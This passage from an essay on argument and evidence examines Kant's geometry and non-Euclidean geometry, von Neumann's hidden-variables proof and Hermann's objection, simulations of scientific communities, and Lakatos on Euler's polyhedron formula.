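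Śrīharṣa's answer seems right about the force of an objection. McKay and Johnson's coin example refutes rule beta whatever they believe about free will, and onlookers can check the example without knowing their views. The *Nyāya-sūtra* lets someone who wants to learn join a truth-seeking discussion without defending a counter-thesis, so it does not treat every critic without a thesis as dishonest. But an onlooker learns less from such a critic's victory than from a victory in vāda, because it can discredit the opponent's argument without supporting any alternative.

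### Skill and slips

How much a debate reveals about a thesis also depends on who defended it. Suppose an expert successfully defends 90% of true theses and 80% of false ones, while a beginner successfully defends 30% and 5%. The table shows how an onlooker who initially gives the thesis a 0.5 probability of being true should revise that probability.

| Defender | Probability after a win | Probability after a loss |
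|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Beginner | 0.86 | 0.42 |

On these figures, an expert's win is weak evidence for a thesis, because the expert usually wins with false theses too. A beginner's win is much stronger evidence, since a beginner seldom wins with a false one. An expert's loss counts more heavily against a thesis than a beginner's loss does.

An onlooker who knows only who won can only rely on such estimates, but one who has heard the argument can examine it. Aristotle observes that traps are hard to foresee while answering questions but easier to see at leisure. A reader of Plato's dialogue has time, as Ctesippus did not, to study the argument about the dog and try the same step with a cloak or a statue.

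## Kant's argument that space must be Euclidean

Readers with plenty of time can still miss a fault if nobody has yet developed the concepts needed to describe it. Immanuel Kant's argument from geometry, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787), had a fault of this kind. Kant took it as certain that geometry describes space correctly, and asked how people can know this without measuring. He answered that space is the form in which the human mind arranges whatever it perceives outside itself. Mathematicians worked out a serious alternative to Euclid's geometry only in the 1820s, and Einstein made a non-Euclidean geometry part of physics in 1915.

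### The argument from geometry

People know something a priori if their knowledge does not rest on experience. A truth is analytic if analysing the concepts in it is enough to establish it, as with "all bachelors are unmarried", and otherwise it is synthetic. By an intuition, Kant means a direct representation of a single thing, in contrast to a general concept. His argument runs roughly as follows:

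1. Geometry consists of necessary truths about space, and people know them a priori.
2. These truths are synthetic.
3. Synthetic knowledge that does not come from experience must rest on an a priori intuition, so people have an a priori intuition of space.
4. They can have one only if space is the form of outer sense, meaning the way the mind orders whatever it perceives as outside itself.
5. So space is the form of outer sense, and everything people perceive as outside them must conform to geometry.

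In *Kant's Views on Non-Euclidean Geometry* (2012), Cuffaro notes that Kant never mentions Euclid by name when he discusses geometry. But in the 1780s geometry meant Euclid's geometry, so Kant's conclusion implies that the space of perceived objects must be Euclidean.

Kant supports premise 1 by arguing that experience could show only that nobody has yet found a space with more than three dimensions, not that there cannot be one. He supports premise 2 with the example of a triangle. A philosopher who only analyses the concept of a three-sided figure will never discover what its angles add up to. A geometer draws a triangle ABC, extends the side BC beyond C, and draws a line through C parallel to BA. This line divides the angle outside the triangle at C into two parts, equal to the angles at A and B. Together with the triangle's own angle at C, these parts make a straight line, so the triangle's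 three angles add up to 180 degrees.

Kant also concluded that space is not a property of things in themselves. Some critics in his own time, and Adolf Trendelenburg in the nineteenth century, replied that space could be both the form of our perception and a property of things in themselves. This objection requires no new mathematics and does not affect premise 1.

### The postulate nobody could prove

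Kant's proof about the triangle depends on Euclid's fifth postulate, the parallel postulate. Its usual modern form is that through a point not on a given line, there is exactly one line in the same plane that never meets the first. This seemed less obvious than Euclid's other postulates, because two lines that approach each other slowly might meet only at an enormous distance, and a hyperbola approaches a straight line for ever without meeting it.

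Mathematicians therefore tried to prove the postulate from the others. John Wallis derived it in the seventeenth century, but only by assuming that figures of the same shape can have different sizes. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri assumed that the postulate was false and looked for a contradiction. He deduced a long series of strange theorems and stopped at one he called "repugnant to the nature of the straight line". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nineteenth Century Geometry*, his idea of that nature came from Euclidean geometry, so he had assumed what he wanted to prove. G. S. Klügel examined many such proofs in a 1763 dissertation and found them all faulty.

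These failures did not count against Kant. If Saccheri had succeeded, the postulate would have followed from the other axioms by logic alone, and Kant would have had less reason to say it needs support from intuition. The failures also did not make people doubt the postulate. Klügel thought Euclid had been right to assume it, and the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1796 that no one could doubt it.

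In the 1820s Nikolai Lobachevsky in Russia and János Bolyai in Hungary independently developed a geometry in which many lines through a point never meet a given line. The angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, by an amount proportional to the triangle's area, and there are no rectangles. Both men thought that this geometry might describe physical space. Lobachevsky tried to find out by calculating the angles of triangles formed by stars, but his results were inconclusive. The full title of Bolyai's *The Science Absolute of Space* (1832) says that the truth of Euclid's axiom "can never be decided a priori". That contradicts premise 1, but neither he nor Lobachevsky had proved that the new geometry was consistent.

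### Triangles on curved surfaces

On the surface of a globe, the angles of a triangle can add up to more than 180 degrees. The counterpart of a straight line on a surface is a path that doesn't turn left or right, which is also the shortest path over short distances. On a globe, these paths are arcs of great circles, such as the equator and the meridians. The triangle formed by the North Pole and two points on the equator a quarter of the way round from each other has three right angles, so its angles add up to 270 degrees.

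For a triangle on a surface with the same curvature *K* everywhere, the rule is:

**angle sum in degrees = 180 + (180/π) × K × area**

A flat plane has *K* = 0. On a sphere of radius *R*, *K* is 1/*R*². The polar triangle covers an eighth of the sphere, an area of π*R*²/2, so the rule adds 90 degrees. The effect is tiny for small triangles. On a perfectly spherical earth, the angles of a triangle with 100 km sides would add up to only about 22 arcseconds more than 180 degrees, too little for a surveyor with poor instruments to notice. If *K* is negative, as in Lobachevsky's geometry, the angles add up to less than 180 degrees.

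Kant's proof fails on the globe because any two great circles meet, so the geometer cannot draw the parallel line through C. In Lobachevsky's geometry, many lines through C never meet BA, but none of them divides the outside angle into parts equal to the angles at A and B.

A Kantian could reply that great circles are curves in ordinary Euclidean space, not straight lines. This is presumably why astronomers and navigators had used spherical triangles for centuries without doubting Euclid. Carl Friedrich Gauss made the reply less secure in 1828, when he proved that the curvature of a surface can be worked out from measurements made within the surface. In a lecture of 1854, Bernhard Riemann extended the idea to spaces of three or more dimensions, which need not lie inside any larger space. It then made sense to ask whether the space we live in is curved, and whether the angles of very large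 triangles in it add up to 180 degrees.

### What a relative consistency proof shows

In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed that Lobachevsky's plane geometry is consistent if Euclid's is. He interpreted the whole Lobachevskian plane as the inside of a Euclidean circle, and the circle's chords as its straight lines. If a point inside the circle is not on a given chord, many chords pass through the point without meeting the given one, so the parallel postulate is false in this interpretation.

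The model also needs a new measure of distance. Suppose that the chord through points P and Q meets the circle at A and B, in the order A, P, Q, B. In a form that Felix Klein gave a few years later, the distance from P to Q is

**½ ln [(AQ × PB) / (AP × QB)]**

where the lengths in the brackets are ordinary Euclidean ones. If the circle has radius 1, a point halfway from the centre to the edge is at a distance of about 0.55 from the centre. A point 90% of the way out is at 1.47 and a point 99% of the way out is at 2.65. The edge itself is infinitely far away, which is why the chords count as endless lines.

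With these definitions, all Euclid's other axioms for the plane hold, and every theorem of Lobachevsky's plane geometry becomes a theorem about chords. A contradiction in his geometry would therefore also be a contradiction in Euclid's. This proves that Lobachevsky's geometry is consistent if Euclid's is, but not that either is consistent. If Euclid's is consistent, nobody can derive the parallel postulate from the other axioms, and the contradiction Saccheri was looking for does not exist.

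This result supports Kant's premise 2. If the denial of the postulate is consistent, the postulate is not a truth of logic. In *Geometry and Arithmetic are Synthetic*, Suber counts non-Euclidean geometry as evidence that Kant was right on this point. Kant himself wrote that the concept of a figure enclosed by two straight lines contains no contradiction, and that such a figure is impossible only because nobody can construct it in space. On a globe, two meridians enclose such a figure because they meet at both poles.

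Cuffaro reports that some defenders of Kant go further and argue that the new geometries depend on Euclid's for their consistency, and so ultimately on the intuition that supports Euclid's axioms. But the dependence is mutual, because Bolyai and Lobachevsky had both found, within their three-dimensional space, a surface on which Euclid's plane geometry holds. A contradiction in Euclid's plane geometry would therefore also produce one in theirs, so the consistency proofs give neither geometry priority.

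### From possible geometries to physical space

The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz attacked the claim that people can picture space only as Euclidean. In articles from the 1860s and 1870s, he argued that people learn the geometry of space from the behaviour of rigid bodies. *The Origin and Meaning of Geometrical Axioms* (1876) describes what someone used to Euclidean space would see in a space like Lobachevsky's. The most distant objects would appear only a limited distance away and would seem to expand as the observer approached. If people can imagine such experiences in detail, the form of their perception does not force Euclid's geometry on them. Many Kantians were unmoved, and could reply that Helmholtz had described Euclidean space containing objects that change size in odd ways.

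The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought no experiment could settle such a dispute. If a huge triangle of light rays had angles adding up to less than 180 degrees, physicists could conclude either that space is non-Euclidean or that light travels along curves in Euclidean space. Federigo Enriques answered in 1906 that a distorting force should vary with circumstances that physicists can change. If the deviation from 180 degrees stayed the same whatever they did, they could reasonably attribute it to space.

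Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, uses Riemann's mathematics to describe space and time together as a four-dimensional whole whose curvature varies from place to place with the matter present. Near the sun, space departs slightly from Euclid's geometry, and this accounts for half of the predicted bending of starlight that astronomers tested in 1919. If the theory is even approximately right about this, premise 1 is false, because Euclidean geometry does not hold exactly of physical space, let alone necessarily.

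Poincaré held that physicists could keep Euclid's geometry by assuming forces that distort every ruler and light ray. This would not rescue Kant's premise, because it makes Euclidean geometry a choice, and Kant needed it to be a necessary truth.

### Three fallback positions

The failure of premise 1 leaves open whether space is the form of outer sense. Kant had other arguments for that view which do not mention geometry. He argued, for instance, that people cannot learn the idea of space by noticing that things lie outside them, since they must already have the idea to notice this. Later Kantians have therefore looked for something weaker than Euclidean geometry for the mind to contribute.

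In 1897 Bertrand Russell held that people know a priori only a more general geometry, which deals with points and lines but not with distances. He thought experiment had to decide among Euclid's geometry, Lobachevsky's and one in which every pair of lines in a plane meets. In all three, curvature is the same everywhere. In Einstein's 1915 theory of general relativity, curvature varies from place to place, so none of the three geometries Russell allowed was right.

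P. F. Strawson, in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), restricted the Kantian claim to the geometry of appearance, meaning how things look or how people picture them. He argued that nobody can picture two different straight lines passing through the same two points, whatever physicists discover about light rays. This restriction protects the claim from general relativity, but the claim is doubtful even for appearances. James Hopkins objected in 1973 that mental images are not precise enough to be exactly Euclidean. Nobody could see or imagine the difference between a triangle whose angles sum to 180 degrees and one whose angles sum to 22 arcseconds more. In 1764, before Kant's book, Thomas Reid had argued that visible figures follow the geometry of a sphere, because the eye alone registers the direction of things but not their distance.

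Strawson's restriction also leaves out most of what Kant wanted to explain. Kant meant geometry to apply to the objects physicists study, such as planets, and not just to how they look. The restricted argument has a different premise and a much narrower conclusion, so it is a substitute for Kant's argument.

Michael Friedman, in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001), kept Kant's connection between geometry and physics but gave up the claim that Euclidean geometry is necessary. He drew on Hans Reichenbach, who in 1920 had distinguished two things Kant meant by calling a principle "a priori", that it cannot be revised and that it makes a body of knowledge possible. On Friedman's view, Newton's law of gravitation could not be stated or tested without Euclidean geometry and the laws of motion, so these were a priori relative to Newton's theory. Riemann's general theory of curved spaces has a similar role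 in Einstein's theory, while the curvature at each place is found by measurement.

Friedman's account of how physicists use mathematics is plausible, but it can't support Kant's conclusion. If the principles changed in 1915, they don't reveal a permanent form of human perception, and we can't infer from them whether space belongs to things in themselves. Friedman also changes the meaning of "a priori", much as van Inwagen changed the meaning of his operator. Continued support for a Kantian view of geometry is therefore poor evidence for Kant's 1781 argument.

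### Objections that nobody could yet state

Before the 1820s, a critic who doubted premise 1 could say that Euclid's parallel postulate was unproven, but could not describe in any detail what space would be like if the postulate were false. Russell remarked that many people had tried to prove the postulate, but none before Gauss had tried to do without it. The idea that space itself might be curved came even later. Laplace and nearly everyone else qualified to judge around 1800 had the same limitation and would have accepted the premise whether or not it was true, so their agreement had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

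Another missing concept concerns the step from premise 2 to intuition. In a 1992 book that Cuffaro discusses, Friedman points out that the logic Kant knew could handle "all men are mortal" but not statements in which one thing depends on others, such as "between any two points there is a third". From that statement, a modern logician can deduce that a line contains infinitely many points. Kant's logic could not express it, so he had to appeal to constructing one point after another. In 1879 Gottlob Frege published a logic that could express such statements, and in 1899 David Hilbert gave axioms from which Euclid's theorems follow without diagrams. Only then could critics show in detail that geometrical proofs do not need intuition. However, Hilbert's axioms are not truths of logic, so his work leaves open how anyone could know that they are true of space.

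Gauss had been working on non-Euclidean geometry since the 1790s, but he published nothing on it because he feared a scandal. In letters to the astronomer Friedrich Bessel, he denied that Euclidean geometry has the certainty of arithmetic, and both men allowed that space might not be Euclidean over astronomical distances. Even after Bolyai and Lobachevsky published, few people paid attention until the late 1860s. So for about four decades, philosophers who took the lack of a serious rival to Euclid as support for Kant were mistaken, because mathematicians had already developed one.

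## Von Neumann's proof and an early objection that had little effect

Kant's early critics lacked the concepts they needed to describe the fault in his argument, but critics of John von Neumann's proof about quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and light, already had the concepts they needed. Von Neumann, a mathematician, published the proof in 1932, and many physicists took it to show that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics. In 1935 the German philosopher and mathematician Grete Hermann identified the assumption that most later writers consider its weak point. Few people noticed, and the criticism became well known only after Bell (1966) made it again in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*.

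### A mathematical answer to a philosophical question

Quantum mechanics generally predicts only probabilities. Physicists can prepare many particles in the same way, measure each one and get different results. One explanation is that the particles already differed in some respect that the theory leaves out, much as the molecules of a gas at one temperature differ in speed. Physicists call such properties hidden variables. If hidden variables fix every result, the probabilities only reflect ignorance, and determinism may be true. A mathematical proof that they cannot exist would settle a question that philosophers had debated for centuries. Kantians had a special interest in the matter, because Kant had argued that people know a priori that every event has a cause.

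Von Neumann concluded that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for a non-statistical description of elementary processes to be possible. He also wrote that there was "no reason and no excuse" to keep talking about causality in nature (translated by Dieks, 2018, in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*). On the same page, he called it an exaggeration to say that causality was finished, since quantum mechanics had gaps and might turn out to be false.

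### The addition rule

In quantum mechanics, an operator is a mathematical object that represents a measurable quantity and determines which results a measurement of it can give. The expectation value of a quantity is its average over a large collection of systems. Von Neumann made four assumptions about operators and averages:

1. Every quantity has an expectation value, which is not negative if the quantity itself cannot be negative.
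2. The expectation value of a sum of quantities is the sum of their expectation values, even if nobody can measure those quantities together.
3. Quantities and operators correspond one to one, and a function of a quantity corresponds to the same function of its operator.
4. A sum of quantities corresponds to the sum of their operators.

From these he derived a formula for all expectation values:

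**Exp(R) = Tr(UR)**

Here *R* is the operator for the quantity, *U* is an operator that describes the collection of systems, and Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries when the product is written as a matrix. Whatever *U* is, some quantities will vary from one system to another. But if hidden variables fixed all results, no quantity would vary in a collection of systems with the same hidden variables. So if the four assumptions hold for such collections, there are no hidden variables.

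The second assumption, the addition rule, is the problem, as electron spin shows. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along the x-axis (σx) or the y-axis (σy) always gives +1 or −1. The sum σx + σy is √2 times the spin along the diagonal between the two axes, so measuring it gives +√2 or −√2, about ±1.41. Each of the three measurements needs a magnet pointing in a different direction, so nobody can make them together on one electron.

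Suppose every electron nevertheless has a definite value for all three quantities. The values of σx and σy can add up only to −2, 0 or 2, never to 1.41 or −1.41, so no assignment of definite values can obey the addition rule.

The averages do obey it. If a physicist prepares electrons whose spin along x is certain to be +1, σx averages 1 and σy averages 0. Quantum mechanics predicts that σx + σy will be +1.41 in about 85% of measurements and −1.41 in 15%, which gives an average of 1.

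### Hermann's objection

Hermann had earned her doctorate in mathematics under Emmy Noether and then joined a school of Kantian philosophers. She wanted to know whether quantum mechanics had refuted the law of causality. She wrote that von Neumann's proof "stands or falls" with the addition rule. Quantum mechanics guarantees the rule for a collection of systems that share a wave function, the theory's full description of a system. Hidden variables would divide that collection into smaller groups, and nothing in the theory implies that the rule holds within each group. Assuming that it does means assuming that no further feature of a system affects the results. Hermann called von Neumann's argument circular because this was what he was supposed to prove.

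Hermann first made the objection in a manuscript of 1933, which she sent to several leading physicists. Paul Dirac seems not to have answered, but Dieks shows from letters of the time that Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Heisenberg's student Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker read the manuscript and discussed how to reply. Von Weizsäcker then wrote to Hermann that the mathematics alone could not rule out a deterministic extension of quantum mechanics, although he thought there were strong physical reasons against one. In a note on the letter, Hermann recorded her surprise that he had conceded the point.

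Heisenberg persuaded her in turn. By June 1934 she accepted that hidden variables were physically unacceptable and looked for another way to defend causality. Her 1935 treatise repeats the objection to von Neumann in a short section, but argues that quantum mechanics needs no hidden variables, because physicists can identify the causes of a result once they have it. The treatise appeared in a series run by her philosophical school. In the same year she published a four-page summary in *Die Naturwissenschaften*, a journal that physicists did read, but the summary did not mention von Neumann.

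### A working counterexample

In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics. In his theory, particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides their motion. A particle in a closed box can be at rest even though a measurement of its momentum never gives zero, because the measurement changes the wave, which sets the particle moving. The measured momentum is therefore not one the particle had beforehand. Louis de Broglie, who had proposed a similar theory in 1927 and dropped it, now admitted that he had overrated von Neumann's theorem.

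Bell later recalled that Bohm's papers had convinced him something was wrong with the proof, but he could not check because von Neumann's book had no English translation until 1955. In his 1966 article, Bell calls the addition rule "a quite peculiar property of quantum mechanical states". He argues that there is no reason to demand it of each hidden state separately, since only the averages over hidden states have to match quantum mechanics.

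He supported this with a small model of a single spin. In the model, each electron carries a hidden number λ that determines the result of every spin measurement and is equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The table shows the results his rule gives for electrons prepared with spin +1 along x.

| λ | Share of electrons | σx | σy | Sum of these two values | Result of measuring σx + σy |
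|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 50% | +1 | +1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| −0.35 to 0 | 35% | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1.41 |
| Below −0.35 | 15% | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Average | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns differ in every group of electrons but have the same average. The model uses only physics and mathematics that von Neumann's first readers already had, so any of them could have found it in 1932.

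The idea behind the proof survived the criticism in a narrower form. Using a 1957 theorem by the mathematician Andrew Gleason, Bell showed that for all but the simplest quantum systems, definite values are impossible even if the addition rule covers only quantities that physicists can measure together. Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved the same result independently. But Bell also pointed out that this version tacitly assumes that the result of a measurement doesn't depend on what else the experimenter measures at the same time. Bohm's theory violates that assumption, so the improved theorem doesn't rule it out either.

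### Did Hermann and Bell read von Neumann correctly?

Bell later grew harsher, calling the proof "foolish" in a 1988 interview. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, replies that Bell misunderstood it. Von Neumann knew that nobody can measure a sum like σx + σy by measuring its parts and adding the results. In his own example, physicists find the energy of an electron in an atom from the light it emits, not by measuring its position and momentum. Bub reads the addition rule as a definition of the sum of two such quantities, so it cannot be a false assumption. On this reading, the proof excludes theories in which hidden variables fix the values of all quantities and those quantities still correspond to operators as they do in quantum mechanics.

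Dieks agrees, and extends the criticism to Hermann. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, defend her and Bell. They point out that the fourth assumption already defines the sum as the quantity that corresponds to the sum of the operators. Given that definition, the addition rule is a substantial claim, and it can fail for hidden states without contradicting quantum mechanics. In their view, von Neumann overlooked this possibility.

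The two sides disagree about which of the table's last two columns should be called "σx + σy". Bub and Dieks give that name to the sum of the two values, which obeys the addition rule by definition but is not what a measurement finds. Mermin and Schack give it to the measured result, which breaks the rule in every group. On either reading, a hidden-variable theory can reproduce every prediction of quantum mechanics, so the remaining dispute is over how much von Neumann claimed. His remark about exaggeration supports Dieks. But he also wrote, in a passage that Bub quotes, that the "established results of quantum mechanics can never be re-derived" with hidden parameters. If "results" means predictions, that is false, because Bohm's theory yields them.

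The disagreement has continued. Acuña sides with Bub and Dieks in *von Neumann's Theorem Revisited* (2021). *Indeterminism and Undecidability* (2020) takes the middle position that the theorem is correct and not circular, but that von Neumann read too much into it.

If Dieks is right, the flawed argument is a cruder one that other people attributed to von Neumann. There is some evidence that this version circulated. Mermin (1993) writes in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* that the proof deterred generations of graduate students, though he gives no examples. De Broglie's admission is better evidence, because he had good reason to want the theorem to be weaker than people thought. As late as 1963, the physicists Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron considered the proof a rather decisive answer. Against this, Dieks notes that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1944 that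 logic does not exclude a return to determinism. When Wolfgang Pauli and Heisenberg criticised Bohm's theory, they objected that it treats position and momentum differently, and did not claim that von Neumann had proved it impossible.

### Mill, Longino and the missing response

In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill says that wrong opinions give way to facts and arguments only if someone brings these before people's minds. Hermann was free to publish her objection, but it did not reach most of the people who relied on von Neumann's proof. A physicist in 1950 could sincerely have said that everyone had had the chance to refute von Neumann and nobody had done so. In the same chapter, Mill denies that truth always triumphs over persecution. He thinks its real advantage is that however often people suppress a true opinion, others will usually rediscover it, until it reappears at a favourable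 moment. This fits Hermann's case less well because nobody had suppressed her objection, though Bell did rediscover it without knowing of her work.

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the philosopher of science Helen Longino proposes four norms that a community needs besides the freedom to criticise. It must have public venues for criticism. It must also have uptake, which means that members respond to criticism and sometimes change their views because of it. Critics and their targets must share some standards. The community must also maintain "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, so that members may give more weight to people who know more but may not let status or power decide whose arguments count.

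The clearest failure was in uptake. Von Weizsäcker granted Hermann's main point in a private letter, but neither he nor Bohr nor Heisenberg seems to have told other physicists about it in print. They had little incentive to, since they rejected hidden variables on other grounds. Such failures can make survival much weaker evidence that a proof is sound. Suppose that a flawed proof has a 90% chance of attracting a correct objection within thirty years, and that a sound proof has a 90% chance of surviving. If the community always acts on correct objections, a flawed proof survives 10% of the time, and the likelihood ratio is 9. If the community acts on only one correct objection in five, a flawed proof survives 82% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 1.1.

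Venues for publishing objections existed but worked badly. Hermann's objection appeared in a Kantian series that physicists were unlikely to read, although she herself left it out of the article they were likely to see. According to Mermin, Bell's manuscript lay in the journal's office for more than a year. Shared standards were adequate for judging Hermann's objection, which anyone who knew the mathematics could check, but less adequate for the rest of her treatise. The philosopher Martin Strauss called her account of causes empty, arguing that causes physicists can identify only afterwards add nothing to the quantum description.

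It is harder to say whether tempered equality failed. Physics World notes that women rarely contributed to physics or philosophy at the time, and Hermann was a philosopher criticising one of the most admired mathematicians alive. Some of this probably mattered. But the letters show that three prominent physicists took her seriously, so Mermin's statement that she seems to have been "entirely ignored" is too strong. None of the letters Dieks cites dismisses her because of her sex or profession. Her politics are another possible explanation for the objection's limited effect, since she worked in the socialist resistance to the Nazis and left Germany in the later 1930s.

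There is therefore strong historical evidence that her objection had little public effect before the historian Max Jammer drew attention to it in 1974, but only weak evidence about why. The evidence also comes from a single case, which people know about only because someone eventually found the objection, so, like Mizrahi's list of faulted theories, it cannot show how often correct objections go unnoticed.

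### Simulated communities

Computer models allow researchers to simulate the same community thousands of times and change one feature at a time. Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) describes scientists who must choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in the new treatment. In every round, each uses the treatment they think is better, shares the results with their neighbours in a network, and updates by Bayes' rule. If they all come to prefer the old treatment when the new one is better, nobody tests the new one any more and the mistake becomes permanent.

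Zollman gave the new treatment a success rate of 50.1%, against 50% for the old one. The difference is so small that the better treatment will look worse in almost half of trials with 1,000 patients. He found that communities in which everyone saw all the results reached agreement fastest but were wrong more often than communities in which each scientist heard from only two others. When everyone saw all the results, a run of bad luck could lead them all to abandon the new treatment at once.

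In a 2010 paper, Zollman compared this with research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Zollman also found that stubbornness can help in the same way as poor communication. If some scientists start with very strong opinions, they keep testing the unpopular option, and a fully connected community does well. But if scientists are both stubborn and poorly connected, they may keep disagreeing for a very long time.

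Von Neumann's proof may have acted like the 1954 study by discouraging work on hidden variables. But Kochen and Specker report in *The Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* that a minority had kept the issue alive for forty years.

Zollman's main result holds only under narrow conditions. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), varied the size of the community, the number of trials in each round and the difference between the treatments. Sparse networks did noticeably better only when the problem was very hard, with few scientists, little data and a tiny difference between the treatments. Otherwise scientists in both kinds of network nearly always found the better treatment, and those in the fully connected one found it sooner. Nobody knows how a dispute like the one over hidden variables would compare on these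 measures, so the models give no reason to think that physicists in the 1930s communicated too much.

Zollman's scientists exchange data rather than arguments, which Gregor Betz modelled directly in *Debate Dynamics* (2013). Each of his debaters holds a position that labels every sentence in a fixed list true or false. The simulation introduces valid arguments one after another. If a debater's position labels an argument's premises true and its conclusion false, the position is inconsistent, and the debater moves to the nearest consistent one. One position counts as the truth, and Betz measured how many labels the debaters shared with it and with each other.

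He tracked the progress of a debate by its inferential density:

**D = (n − log₂ s) / n**

Here *n* is the number of sentences and *s* is the number of positions that are still consistent. With 20 sentences, about a million positions are consistent at first, and *D* is 0. When only 1,024 remain, *D* is 0.5, and when only the truth remains, *D* is 1. Betz found that debaters tended to move closer to each other and to the truth as density rose. Early in a debate, however, agreement was a poor sign of truth.

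A case with three sentences shows why a few good arguments may not help. Suppose all three are true, and a debater accepts the first two but rejects the third. A valid argument from the first two to the third makes this position inconsistent. The debater can repair it with one change, by accepting the third sentence or by rejecting either of the others. Accepting the third makes all three labels correct, but rejecting either of the others leaves only one correct. If all three repairs are equally likely, the argument lowers the expected number of correct labels from 2 to about 1.67.

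Over a long debate, the improvement in Betz's simulations partly follows from their design, because valid arguments can never rule out the true position and they gradually eliminate the others. The simulations also assume that debaters respond to every argument that makes their position inconsistent, but Hermann's objection did not get such a response.

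## Euler's polyhedron formula and its counterexamples

Hermann's objection drew almost no public reply, whereas mathematicians spent much of the nineteenth century replying to objections to Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra. A polyhedron is a solid with flat faces and straight edges, such as a cube or a pyramid. In 1750 Euler noticed a relation between the number of its corners (*V*), edges (*E*) and faces (*F*):

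**V − E + F = 2**

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pyramid with a square base gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. Euler admitted that he had no strict proof at first, but he thought the many successful cases left no doubt that the formula holds for any solid.

*Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) and its three further instalments tell what happened next as a debate between a teacher and his pupils. Imre Lakatos was a Hungarian-born philosopher who had learned much from Popper. His footnotes name the mathematicians who actually made the pupils' arguments.

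### Cauchy's proof

The teacher begins with a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave in 1811:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and has a surface of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat without tearing it. Only a face has gone, so if the flat network has a total of 1, the polyhedron had a total of 2. For the cube, the network has 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals across the faces of the network until they are all triangles. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. For the cube, it is now 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
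3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the whole network also had a total of 1.

Lakatos calls an example that refutes a step of a proof a local counterexample, and one that refutes the conclusion a global counterexample. Step 3 has a local counterexample, because removing a triangle from the middle of the network takes away a face but no edges. The teacher therefore allows only triangles on the boundary to be removed. A pupil then removes boundary triangles in an order that eventually splits the network in two, and the removal that splits it takes away two edges but no corner. The teacher then claims only that some safe order exists. Cauchy had thought such an order trivially easy to find, but according to Lakatos, nobody proposed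 a proof that one always exists until H. Reichardt did in 1941.

### Solids that break the formula

The global counterexamples were more damaging. In 1809, two years before Cauchy's proof, Louis Poinsot published one called the small stellated dodecahedron, a spiky solid whose faces are twelve intersecting five-pointed stars. Johannes Kepler had drawn it in 1619. In 1812–13 Simon Lhuilier described a cube with a cubical cavity, an idea he got from seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals. He also described a solid with a tunnel through it, like a picture frame. A square frame with mitred corners has four faces each on the front, back, outside and inside.

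| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubical cavity | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small stellated dodecahedron | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |

These solids also refute step 1 of the proof. For example, if someone cuts a face out of the picture frame, the rest will not lie flat without tearing. A rubber frame would inflate into a ring, not into a ball as a rubber cube would.

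### Four kinds of reply

Monster-barring saves the formula by redefining its terms so that the counterexample no longer counts. A pupil called Delta says that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the cube with a cavity is really two polyhedra. He excludes the stars because the sides of a polygon must not cross. He excludes the frame because every plane through a point in its tunnel cuts it in two separate places. In 1890 the French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières used the arguments about the cavity and the tunnel, and wrote that Cauchy's proof should have ended all doubt. De Jonquières could have claimed that the formula had survived for 140 years, but he was using Euler's words to defend a narrower claim.

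Monster-barring can go as far as defining a polyhedron as a thing for which V − E + F = 2. Ludwig Schläfli came close in 1852 when he said that the small stellated dodecahedron was not a genuine polyhedron because it did not satisfy the formula. Under such a definition, no counterexample is possible, and the formula gives no information about any solid.

Exception-barring means accepting the counterexamples and restricting the formula to other solids. Lhuilier listed the exceptions he knew and was confident that there were no more. Twenty years later, Friedrich Hessel found that two tetrahedra joined along an edge give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. A more cautious version restricts the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents, cavities or tunnels. The restricted claim is true, but it leaves out many solids that satisfy the formula, such as an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2). It also doesn't explain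 why convexity should matter. Strawson made a similar retreat when he restricted Kant's claim to the geometry of appearance.

Monster-adjustment reinterprets the counterexample so that it obeys the formula. The visible surface of the small stellated dodecahedron has 60 triangles, 90 edges and 32 corners, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Poinsot, who announced in 1809 that this solid breaks the formula, wrote in 1858 that the formula holds for every polyhedron, including the star-shaped ones. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but if defenders pick whichever count gives 2, the solid no longer tests the formula.

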